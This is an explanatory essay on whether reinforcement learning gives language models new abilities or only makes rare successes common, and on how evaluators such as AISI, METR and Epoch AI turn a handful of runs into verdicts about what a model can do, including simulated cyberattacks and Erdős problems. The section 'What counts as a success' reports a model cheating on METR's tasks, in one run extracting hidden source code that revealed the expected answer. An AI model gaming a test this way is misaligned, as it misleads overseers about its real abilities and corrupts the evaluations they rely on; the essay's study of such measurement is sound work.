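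## Whether training adds abilities or makes rare successes common

If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, its developers can reward the successful attempt to make similar attempts more frequent. This might raise the success probability $p$ from 0.1% to 80%. Since 2025, researchers have argued about whether such training gives a model new abilities or only makes it do more often what it could already do. Part of the disagreement is about what it means to say that a model could already solve a problem.

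### Rewarding the attempts that succeed

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from rewards. When answers are checkable, the training software draws a group of answers to one problem, often 8 or 16. A checker gives each answer a reward $r$ of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A common method called GRPO then scores each answer against the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

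The method changes the model's weights to make answers with positive scores more probable and answers with negative scores less probable. If one answer in a group of 16 is right, it scores about 3.9, and each wrong answer scores about −0.26. If all 16 are wrong, they all get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from them.

When $p$ is 0.001, about one in 63 groups of 16 contains a correct answer. When $p$ is one in a million, about one in 62,500 does, so training on that problem almost never starts. The model may still improve on it, because training on other problems changes the same weights.

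### The base model catches up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues compared models before and after this kind of training. They used Qwen2.5 models of three sizes and Llama-3.1-8B for mathematics, and ran similar comparisons for programming and problems with pictures. They sampled up to 128 answers per problem on some problem sets and up to 1,024 on others.

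With one attempt per problem, the trained models did better than the base models they started from. After tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then usually passed them. On Minerva, a set with many physics problems, the largest base model was about nine percentage points ahead after 128 attempts. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a trained model started nearly 30 points ahead, but its base model overtook it.

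Yue and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 competition problems and measured how many of those problems it solved as training went on.

| Training steps | Correct on one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% |

An example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a base model has a $p$ of 1% on each of 100 problems. After training, $p$ is 90% on 80 of them and zero on the other 20. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 72 on average and the base model solves one. But the trained model can never solve more than 80, and the base model passes 80 on average after about 160 attempts per problem.

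Yue and colleagues conclude that the training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, and that the base model limits what the trained model can do. Some of their results support this less clearly. On 500 easier mathematics problems, six versions of the model, each trained by a different method, solved between 96.4% and 97.4% within 256 attempts, compared with 96.2% for the base model. In a sample of their programming results, the base model solved 23 problems and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had not solved.

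### What 1,024 attempts measure

The conclusion depends on treating pass@k at a large $k$ as a measure of what a model can do. Yue and colleagues argue that an average score underestimates a model that fails a hard problem on a few attempts but would solve it with more. They reject majority voting as a measure of capacity because the vote may discard a correct answer the model produced. They anticipate the UNIFORM objection and reply that base models succeed within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is a practical number to run.

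This reply replaces the possibility account with a rate account that has a very low threshold, a success rate per attempt $p$ of roughly 0.07% for 1,024 attempts or 0.5% for 128. The finding is then that training raises the success rate well above these thresholds on many problems and lowers it below them on some others.

The sampling settings matter too. The program sampled only from the most likely tokens that together held 95% of the probability. Training usually makes a model's choices less varied, so the same cutoff may remove more solutions from the trained model than from the base model. When the researchers raised the trained model's temperature until its answers varied as much as the base model's, it did slightly better but still did worse than the base model.

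Some successes may also be lucky guesses, especially on AIME, where random guessing would solve about 19 of the 30 problems within 1,024 attempts. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23, and its trained version solved 19 of those.

Yue and colleagues therefore removed 12 problems that the base model could occasionally answer without any reasoning, then read the models' correct answers to the hardest remaining problems. Leaving aside one unclear case, the base model had at least one sound solution for five of six problems, and the trained model for four of six. On grade-school problems that each model got right less than 5% of the time, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23 of 25.

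They print two of the base model's AIME solutions as examples of correct reasoning. One concerns the belongings of a town's 900 residents. The model's final method is sound, but it adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then adds 437 and 468 and gets 805 instead of 905. It subtracts the second total from the first, and because both are 100 too small, the result is right. This is a lucky success in the strict sense, and they accepted it even though they were looking for such cases. One such case doesn't undermine the grade-school figures, where the working is easier to check, but six AIME problems are a small sample.

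### Counting only sound solutions

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, object mainly that a sample can reach the right answer by luck. They count a sample as correct only if both its answer and its reasoning are right. They call this measure CoT-Pass@K, where CoT stands for "chain of thought", the written reasoning. A second language model judged each solution's reasoning several times.

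With this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model scored higher than its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024 on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The 2025 problems are the better evidence because they appeared after the base model's training data ended. The advantage was less clear on two easier sets, and training brought no improvement on Minerva.

The result depends on the judge's accuracy. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) tests the measure by planting errors separately in a solution's reasoning and in its final answer. It describes the measure reducing to ordinary pass@k, and finds that the scores depend on details such as how much text the judge may write before being cut off.

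Wen and colleagues also prove that rewarding right answers can favour sound reasoning even when the reasoning itself isn't checked, provided that sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does. Suppose that 5% of a model's attempts are soundly reasoned and 90% of these are right, while 10% of the others are right by luck. About two thirds of the rewarded attempts are then unsound. But training still favours sound reasoning overall, because sound attempts get an average reward of 0.9 and unsound ones 0.1, compared with 0.14 across all attempts. The argument requires some sound attempts to begin with, so it explains how training makes sound reasoning more common but not where the first sound attempt comes from.

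*Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) deals with luck more simply by stopping at 32 attempts, because more attempts give flawed reasoning more chances to reach the right answer by luck. This limit is also a choice of threshold, since a problem with a $p$ of about 2% has an even chance of being solved within 32 attempts. Training can also reward a model whenever at least one of $K$ answers is right. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) describes this objective, which is useful because users often look through several answers for one that works.

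### Problems the base model never solved

Programming tasks are a better test because they leave little room for guessing. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model first on mathematics and then on programming. On recent contest problems it stayed about 10 points ahead of its starting model at every number of attempts from 1 to 1,024, so the curves never crossed. It also solved 53 problems, from two sets, that the starting model had failed 64 times in a row. Those 64 failures show only that $p$ was probably below about 5%, so the comparison over 1,024 attempts is stronger evidence. The starting model had already learned from the solutions of a much stronger model, which may have given the later training more to work with. (Yue and colleagues agree that learning from a stronger model's solutions can add new reasoning patterns.)

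Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, looked for problems that a model never solved. They used puzzles from *Manufactoria*, a 2010 computer game in which players build a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a new notation for the factories so that no model could have seen solutions written in it. In one family of puzzles, the factory must accept robots whose tape contains a certain sequence of colours.

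A 4-billion-parameter model failed all 100 test puzzles 128 times each. By the rule of three, 12,800 failures put its average $p$ below about 0.02%. Ordinary training achieved nothing, since every answer got a reward of zero. The researchers then trained in two stages:

1. They rewarded each program for the share of test cases it passed. This soon stopped helping, and fewer than 0.01% of the programs passed every test.
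2. They went back to rewarding only complete successes. The success rate stayed under 1% for about 450 steps and then rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

Each step used 768 answers, so a success rate of 0.01% would produce about one complete success every 13 steps. The second stage may therefore have had very few complete successes to learn from at the start. On a harder family of puzzles, the success rate stayed at zero throughout, even with rewards for partial success.

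Sun and colleagues also cite ProRL, a method of longer training that improved a model on letter puzzles its base model did poorly on.

Other experiments test whether training can teach a model to combine skills it already has. Sun and colleagues trained a model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. After learning each kind of motion separately, it succeeded on 60% to 70% of problems that combined two kinds, up from almost none. It still almost never succeeded on problems that needed a different approach. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models to make a target number from a list of numbers. They found that the training carried over to longer lists and to arrangements of steps absent from the training problems.

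The results in mathematics are less encouraging. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had learned two mathematical skills separately usually failed on problems that needed both, and accuracy on problems that required a new strategy stayed near zero in most settings. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models learned to solve chains of three to five linked problems only if their earlier training had included chains of two. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports more success at combining skills, provided the model has first learned each one well. Learning the component skills first seems to matter a great deal, but the results conflict on whether it is enough.

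### Three verdicts on the same training

The table compares three ways of judging a change in $p$. The last column uses a threshold of 50% as an example.

| Change in $p$ | Possibility account | Solved within 1,024 attempts | Rate account |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 0.1% to 80% | No new ability | Chance of being solved rises from 64% to 100% | New ability |
| From 0.1% to 0.001% | No ability lost | Chance of being solved falls from 64% to 1% | No ability lost |
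| From one in a billion to 99% | No new ability | Newly solved | New ability |

*The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* (2025) adopts the possibility account and derives from it that reinforcement learning from human ratings doesn't extend a model's capabilities. But under plain sampling, the same reasoning applies to every kind of training, as UNIFORM illustrates, so the result isn't specific to reinforcement learning.

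The rate account fits the student who asks once, since her chance of a correct answer rises from one in a thousand to four in five. For the mathematician with a proof checker, training cuts the number of samples she needs for a 99% chance of a proof from about 4,600 to three. She could solve the problem either way, so training only saves her some computing time. If $p$ was one in a billion before training, though, she would have needed billions of samples, and training gives her a proof she could not have obtained in practice.

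### Latent ability

People who think that training only makes rare successes common often say that it reveals latent abilities. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, uses this phrase for the finding that base models catch up. "Latent ability" could mean only that $p$ is above zero, which is the possibility account, or it could mean that the model is able to learn the task. Lewis was able to learn Finnish, but nobody would say that he had a latent ability to speak it.

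A more useful meaning of "latent ability" is that the model already has the competence but something keeps it from showing, as with a fluent Finnish speaker who is too shy to speak. This differs from a bare possibility of success, because UNIFORM has no hidden competence, and from a high success rate, because a shy speaker may have a very low one. If a model has latent ability in this sense, a small change that contains no information about the task should be enough to reveal it.

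In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) identified patterns of activity that training had strengthened inside a small model, mostly ones connected with layout and the steps of a solution. When they added these patterns to the base model as it worked, the share of its answers that were both right and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, about the same as the trained model's 17.5%. Accuracy changed much less when they ignored the format. The early training therefore mostly brought out an existing ability to write answers where the grader would find them, not a hidden ability to do harder mathematics.

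In another model, they found 29 grade-school problems that the base model got wrong when it always took the most probable token but that the trained model got right. When they sampled the base model 64 times on each problem, it solved all 29 at least once, and about 23.5% of single attempts were correct. Calling the base model's ability on these problems "latent" means little more than that the first test took only one answer per problem.

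Du and colleagues also mention others' work in which rewards unrelated to correctness improved a model's accuracy. Such rewards can't teach mathematics, so the improvement must come from something the model had already learned. In contrast, 2,000 more steps of training raised accuracy regardless of format from 30.0% to 40.8%, which Du and colleagues consider a modest but real gain in reasoning.

The puzzle experiment is the clearest case of a skill that was not latent. Training took hundreds of steps and had to use feedback on puzzles of the same kind. When the model was prepared on other puzzles instead, practice at matching colour patterns led to mastery, but practice at reading the tape as a number, which was about equally hard, did not. If a badly chosen format or a reluctance to try had been hiding the ability, the kind of practice probably would not have mattered so much.

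Yue and colleagues also use perplexity as evidence that the trained model's answers resemble the base model's own. Perplexity is low when a model gives each token of a text a high probability. On the two problems they tested, the base model's perplexity for the trained model's answers was as low as for its own most likely answers. But a text of $T$ tokens with perplexity $q$ has a probability of only $q^{-T}$, which is about 1 in $10^{41}$ for 1,000 tokens and a perplexity of 1.1. Every long answer is improbable in this way, so a low perplexity shows that the trained model writes like the base model, but not how often the base model would reach a correct answer.

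A more direct test would be to give the base model the first line of a successful solution and sample the rest. If a model that hardly ever solves the geometry problem finishes the proof 90% of the time when given the opening "reflect the point", it can already carry out the proof, and training only needs to make it choose that opening more often.

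## Verdicts in evaluation reports and records of problems solved once

Companies and governments deciding what to do about a new model rarely know its exact success probability on a task, let alone where its successes come from. They run the model a few times, often ten and sometimes only once, and then report that it can or can't do the task. The number of successes needed to say that a model "can" do a task varies widely between reports, and so do the reasons for accepting that number.

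### Three runs out of ten

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures how far a model can carry a cyberattack without human help on "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network. The attack has 32 steps and ends with control of the whole network. AISI estimates that it would take people about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, in April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

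"First model to finish" describes AISI's runs and is weaker evidence about earlier models than it seems. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, didn't finish in any of its 10 attempts, but that result is compatible with a success probability of up to about 26%. Mythos Preview finished in three of ten, which is compatible with a probability as low as 7%. So the finishing counts alone can't show that Mythos Preview was more likely to finish.

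The number of steps completed is better evidence. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and Opus 4.6 averaged 16. But three full runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps that Mythos Preview completed, so its seven failed runs averaged about 18, only a little above Opus 4.6's average. The difference between the models comes mostly from the full runs, which can't be flukes because a model can't complete 32 linked attack steps by accident.

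AISI concluded that the model is "at least capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once given access to the network. The sentence describes the target but omits the success rate. This seems reasonable, because the simulated network had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and these are bigger gaps in the evidence than the difference between a 30% and a 60% success rate. The Decoder, a news site, went further in its headline, *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*, although the summary below it reports 3 successes in 10 attempts and mentions the lack of defenders.

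AISI was also careful about claiming that a model cannot do something. Mythos Preview failed to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which represents an industrial control system. AISI pointed out that the model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure didn't show that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. Weeks later, in May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint, a version of the same model saved later in its development, finished "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts.

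Several models have now finished "The Last Ones". The table adds the 95% confidence interval for each success probability.

| Model | Finished | Success probabilities compatible with the count |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Claude Opus 5, early checkpoint | 8 of 10 | 44% to 97% |

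onyxdigital's *It was in the system card* quotes the count for Opus 5 from the model's system card, the developer's report on its tests of the model. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives AISI's earlier figure for GPT-5.5, which was 2 in 10.

These intervals are so wide that most of the ranking could be luck. If we randomly assigned the two Mythos checkpoints' nine finishes among their 20 runs, the newer checkpoint would get six or more about 18% of the time. The case that the newer checkpoint was better also rests on "Cooling Tower". Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that a public argument about whether Mythos Preview was overrated arose partly because people unknowingly tested different checkpoints, and partly because they used tests so easy that both rival models scored near the maximum.

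### When one success is enough

Harding and Sharadin, whose definition of capability requires reliable success, allow that for some harmful capabilities, success in a single situation may be cause for concern. The exception is reasonable because someone who wants to break into a network can keep trying and needs to get in only once. A released model also has many users, and if 10,000 of them each try a task once with a 0.001 probability of success, about ten will succeed. Testers with limited time and money also probably see less of what a model can do than a determined attacker would. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving when its attempts reached their limit of 100 million tokens.

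Some evaluators therefore report what a model has done at least once. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, reports that OpenAI's model solved 20 of 22 short security challenges "at least once". It also gives average success rates for longer tests. On one set, the average rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, to 59% for Astra. On another, Astra averaged 63% on the easy challenges, 30% on the medium ones and 39% on the hard ones, so the difficulty labels don't match how hard the challenges are for the model. Neither model solved any of the "elite" challenges.

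Like any pass@k, a score of 20 out of 22 depends heavily on the number of attempts. An average success rate does not, and Anthropic used one, pass@1, for Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges. *Section 3*, hugobowne's notes on the Mythos Preview system card, reports that Mythos Preview scored 100% on the 35 challenges Anthropic ran, against 89% for Claude Opus 4.5. At 100%, pass@1 and pass@k are equal, because a model that succeeds on every attempt also succeeds at least once.

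The policies that these tests serve usually say only that a model "can" do something. In OpenAI's framework for deciding which safeguards a model needs, the highest level for cybersecurity is Critical. One way for a model to reach it is to be able to find and exploit previously unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". This condition roughly specifies how many systems the model must be able to attack, but it sets no success rate. Under a literal reading, a model that got into each of many such systems once in a thousand attempts would meet it.

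The objection to counting one success is that it overstates the threat. Attackers in the real world can't always try again, and they can't always tell a working attack from a useless one. We can put numbers on the first difficulty. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and that the defenders notice a failed attempt with probability $d$ and then shut the attacker out for good. If the attacker keeps going until one or the other happens, the chance of getting in is

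$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,d}$$

| Success probability per attempt | Defenders never notice | They notice 10% of failures | They notice 50% | They notice every failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 81% | 46% | 30% |
| 3% | 100% | 24% | 6% | 3% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

If the defenders never notice anything, one success in testing is nearly all we need to know, since the rate affects only how long the attacker has to wait. If they notice even a tenth of the failures, a model with a $p$ of 30% is a serious danger, but one with a $p$ of 0.1% hardly is. A rule that counts both as "can" is therefore a sensible precaution for undefended systems but a poor description of the risk to defended ones. The objection is weaker when the attacker can rehearse in private, for example on a copy of the network.

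The verdict "cannot rule out" requires even less evidence. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level. An evaluator needs evidence of a high enough success rate to say that a model can do something, but needs only to lack evidence that the rate is too low to say "cannot rule out". Small tests almost never provide that evidence. Ten failures out of ten, for example, can't rule out a rate of 20%. OpenAI had more than a lack of contrary evidence, since it cited large gains in its internal tests and the opinions of experts.

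The same arithmetic applies to safety claims about good behaviour, except that the rare event is the model misbehaving rather than succeeding. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a statement to it that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

### Abilities with a rate attached

The research organisation METR includes the success rate in its verdicts. It tests models mostly on software tasks and measures the length of each task by how long it takes skilled people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which the predicted success rate is 80%.

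METR runs each model several times on each task, marks every run as a pass or a fail, and fits a curve to the results:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the human time for the task, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Solving for $t$ gives the horizon at any success rate $p$:

$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

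On METR's older set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. So "it can do tasks that take people nearly five hours" and "it can do tasks that take people about half an hour" are both fair descriptions of the same model. These two figures imply a $\beta$ of about 0.58, which we can use to calculate the curve's horizons at other success rates.

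| Required success rate | Task length for Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 99% | 7 seconds |
| 95% | 2 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 20% | 52 hours |
| 0.1% | 74 years |

The top and bottom rows are not credible estimates, because METR publishes horizons only at 50% and 80% and its current task set has nothing longer than 30 hours. The table does show how a time horizon would change if one success in a thousand were enough for "can". A claim of ability at that rate would reflect the shape of the formula rather than measured performance.

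Even the middle rows are less certain than they look. In a post on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) gave the 50% horizon for Opus 4.5 a 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The post's author, who helped devise the method, said he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. He added that the 80% horizon isn't a fully separate measurement, because both horizons come from a single two-parameter curve fitted to all the results.

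As an experiment, METR (2026) changed every failure by Claude Opus 4.6 on a task shorter than 15 minutes into a success. The altered record is strictly better than the real one, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours. The curve could drop more steeply because it was no longer fitted to occasional failures on trivial tasks. Other reasonable ways of fitting the results lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizons by up to 100%.

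A 50% horizon also averages over different tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR found that, among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The averaging matters more at success rates other than 50%. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* points out that "80% success" could refer to a task of average difficulty for its length or to a randomly chosen task of that length. The second standard is harder to meet, because a few very difficult tasks pull the average down. METR's figures are closer to the first, but someone who gives a model whatever work comes in needs the second.

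Researchers also don't agree that the success rate should be fixed. People fail at long tasks too, and *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes using the longest task length at which a model is more reliable than the people METR hired. By that standard, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. A comparison with people seems fairer than an arbitrary rate if the question is whether to replace people with models. But it makes a model's ability depend on who else took the test, a difficulty that also arose for baseball players.

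AISI uses an 80% horizon for its short cybersecurity tasks. It estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, in AISI's own testing setup, with 2.5 million tokens per task, provided that the tasks resemble those in its collection. Few statements about what a model can do are this complete. AISI deliberately keeps the token budget small, because without a limit the newest models succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon.

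### Is half good enough?

In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI progress, replied that people alarmed by this result were ignoring the success rate. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he wrote that the 50% level is arbitrary and that a chart requiring no more than that "does not address reliable performance". He accepted that METR's tasks might no longer be hard enough to test Mythos Preview at 50%, but thought there was plenty of room left at 80%, and more at 95%.

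METR's website explains why it doesn't use a rate such as 99%. That would take many more tasks, including very short ones, and a few broken tasks would distort the result. METR also notes that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar speeds, so it expects horizons at higher rates to do the same. According to the post on the measure's limits, a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks for each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% were impossible to pass, every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

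This addresses how fast the horizons grow, but Marcus's complaint is about how long they are. Two horizons can double equally fast while one stays ten times shorter than the other, and a company that needs 99% reliability has to wait until the shorter one is long enough for its tasks. The post supports his point, since it says that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. The evidence about growth rates is also weaker than it seems, because METR gets both horizons from the same fitted curve.

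Marcus's claim about room at 80% doesn't hold everywhere. On AISI's cybersecurity tasks, Mythos Preview succeeded every time on all six of the tasks that take experts eight hours or more, and GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five of them, even with the small budget. Requiring a higher success rate would change nothing on those tasks, though there are only six of them, all in one field.

Whether 50% is a low bar also depends on whether the user has a checker that can throw away the half that fails.

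### What counts as a success

The success rate has a definite value only once someone has decided which runs succeeded. METR had trouble deciding this in June 2026, when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol and found the highest rate of cheating it had detected in any public model on its standard setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting a fault in the test or using a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one run, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the 50% horizon in three ways.

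| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

METR normally counts them as failures, but it didn't regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. (OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication. METR said that it had made no changes to its conclusions as a result.)

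Each row corresponds to a different question about ability. If we split the success probability as before, into $p = t \times s + c$, a cheating run that passes belongs to $c$, the successes that don't come from real attempts at the task. Counting the run as a success leaves $c$ in the score. Counting it as a failure removes $c$ but treats the run as a failed attempt, which it may not have been. A model that cheats because cheating is quicker might have solved the task honestly if forced to. Harding and Sharadin's protocol recommends leaving the run out, which is meant to isolate $s$, the chance that a real attempt succeeds.

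In this case, their method gave by far the widest interval, because discarding the cheating runs left no data for several of the long tasks. The remaining runs are also a biased sample if the model cheats most on tasks it finds difficult. Counting cheats as failures gives a figure that is too low if the model could have succeeded without cheating, but it shows how often the model does the work as specified, which a user would want to know. To estimate what the model could do if it stopped cheating, METR would need a version of the test where cheating was impossible.

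### Sixty-eight open problems

A single correct proof establishes a theorem, no matter how many other attempts failed. Open problems in mathematics are therefore the strongest case for the observer who was impressed by attempt 612.

In September 2026, Epoch AI published a test of 68 unsolved problems that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős had posed or made popular. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose the ones he considered most interesting and difficult. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, so a program can check the result. Because the problems were unsolved, no model could have memorised the solutions. Each of five models got one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours (Epoch AI, *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, and the other four solved none.

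Epoch made further attempts with Astra, some with larger budgets or a different setup, and did not count them in the score. Including those attempts, Astra solved five problems at least once. *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom's paper on the test, gives the record for each problem.

| Problem | Result | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
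| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Published records of AI discoveries seldom report how many attempts succeeded, which would separate results that otherwise look alike. Astra's results on problems 74 and 548 are equally good mathematics, but they support different conclusions about its ability. Mathematicians had failed to settle problem 74 for decades, and Astra disproved it in every attempt, by what the authors think are three distinct arguments. On almost any account of ability, Astra can solve problem 74. It succeeded in one of three attempts at problem 548, which is compatible with a success probability anywhere from about 1% to 91%. Those attempts also had different budgets, so there isn't strictly one probability to estimate.

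Epoch made 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining problems, two to five on each, and none succeeded. By the rule of three, Astra's average success probability on these problems was probably below 2% per attempt. But three failures in a row on a single problem leave open a success probability as high as 63%, and the 56 could easily include one or two that Astra would solve on the next try.

Whether a problem counts as solved here depends on a spending limit. Astra also disproved problem 1 during the scored run, but the result doesn't count because it cost $405 at Astra's actual prices, which was over the limit. OpenAI hadn't announced those prices when Epoch ran the test, so Epoch tracked spending using an older model's prices, which turned out to be about half as high. With a $500 limit, the score would have been at least three problems instead of two.

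Adamczewski and Bloom estimate the expected cost of a solution at roughly $10,000, from a $300 budget and a 3% success rate. The additional attempts were much less efficient. All the attempts together cost over $220,000 and solved five problems, or more than $44,000 each. That is still cheap for a result that Bloom thinks would merit a paper in a high-level journal, but a reader who saw only the $47 disproof of problem 74 would greatly underestimate how much Astra's solutions cost on average.

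### Failures that nobody reports

Epoch built the test partly because most announcements of this kind leave out the failures. Adamczewski and Bloom call the announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator" and cite the mathematician Terence Tao, who complained in a 2026 lecture that "successes are announced and failures are not".

Suppose a company announces ten new theorems. If its model attempted 20 problems, its success rate is 50%, and a mathematician with a similar problem has good reason to ask for access. The same ten proofs could also come from 2,000 attempts, a success rate of 0.5%, in which case she would probably do better to work on the problem herself. OpenAI made an announcement of this type on 1 August, covering ten results by Astra. According to Quanta Magazine, the results included solutions to three Erdős problems, and many mathematicians saw such advances as a phase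 transition in what AI could do in their field.

Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* draws a more limited conclusion from that summer's results, calling them an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to research mathematics. This is the possibility account, and it is the right one here because the question was whether such contributions happen at all. It doesn't establish which problems AI can solve or how often an attempt will succeed.

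An earlier experiment did report its denominator. Adamczewski and Bloom describe how Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-searching program on all 353 statements of Erdős problems that volunteers had written in Lean by then. It settled nine, or about 2.5%. Successes can also need careful counting. The nine statements belonged to seven problems, and the program unambiguously resolved only four of them, since some statements were easier variants or covered only one part of a question.

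When failures go unrecorded, older models can also look weaker than they are. After OpenAI's August announcement, people gave some of the same problems to models that were already available. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes a report that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable had both since proved one of the ten results, the existence of non-sofic groups, in their ordinary chat interfaces. Before August, a cautious observer might have said that no model could prove this, although hardly anyone had asked one to. Still, the comparison isn't quite fair to Astra, because people chose the problem knowing that an AI had already solved it. Knowing that a problem can be solved helps a lot in deciding how many attempts to make.

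Verdicts of "cannot" go out of date quickly in this field. By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved. Twelve of them were among the 63 that Astra had not solved in any attempt Epoch reported on 1 September. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI, which released more than 700 proofs at once in October. Epoch AI lists solutions from elsewhere separately from its own runs and doesn't count them towards any model's score. A mathematician can use all 17 results, but to judge how likely the same methods are to settle one of the other 51 problems, she would need to know how many of those 51 OpenAI's model had also tried, and how many times.
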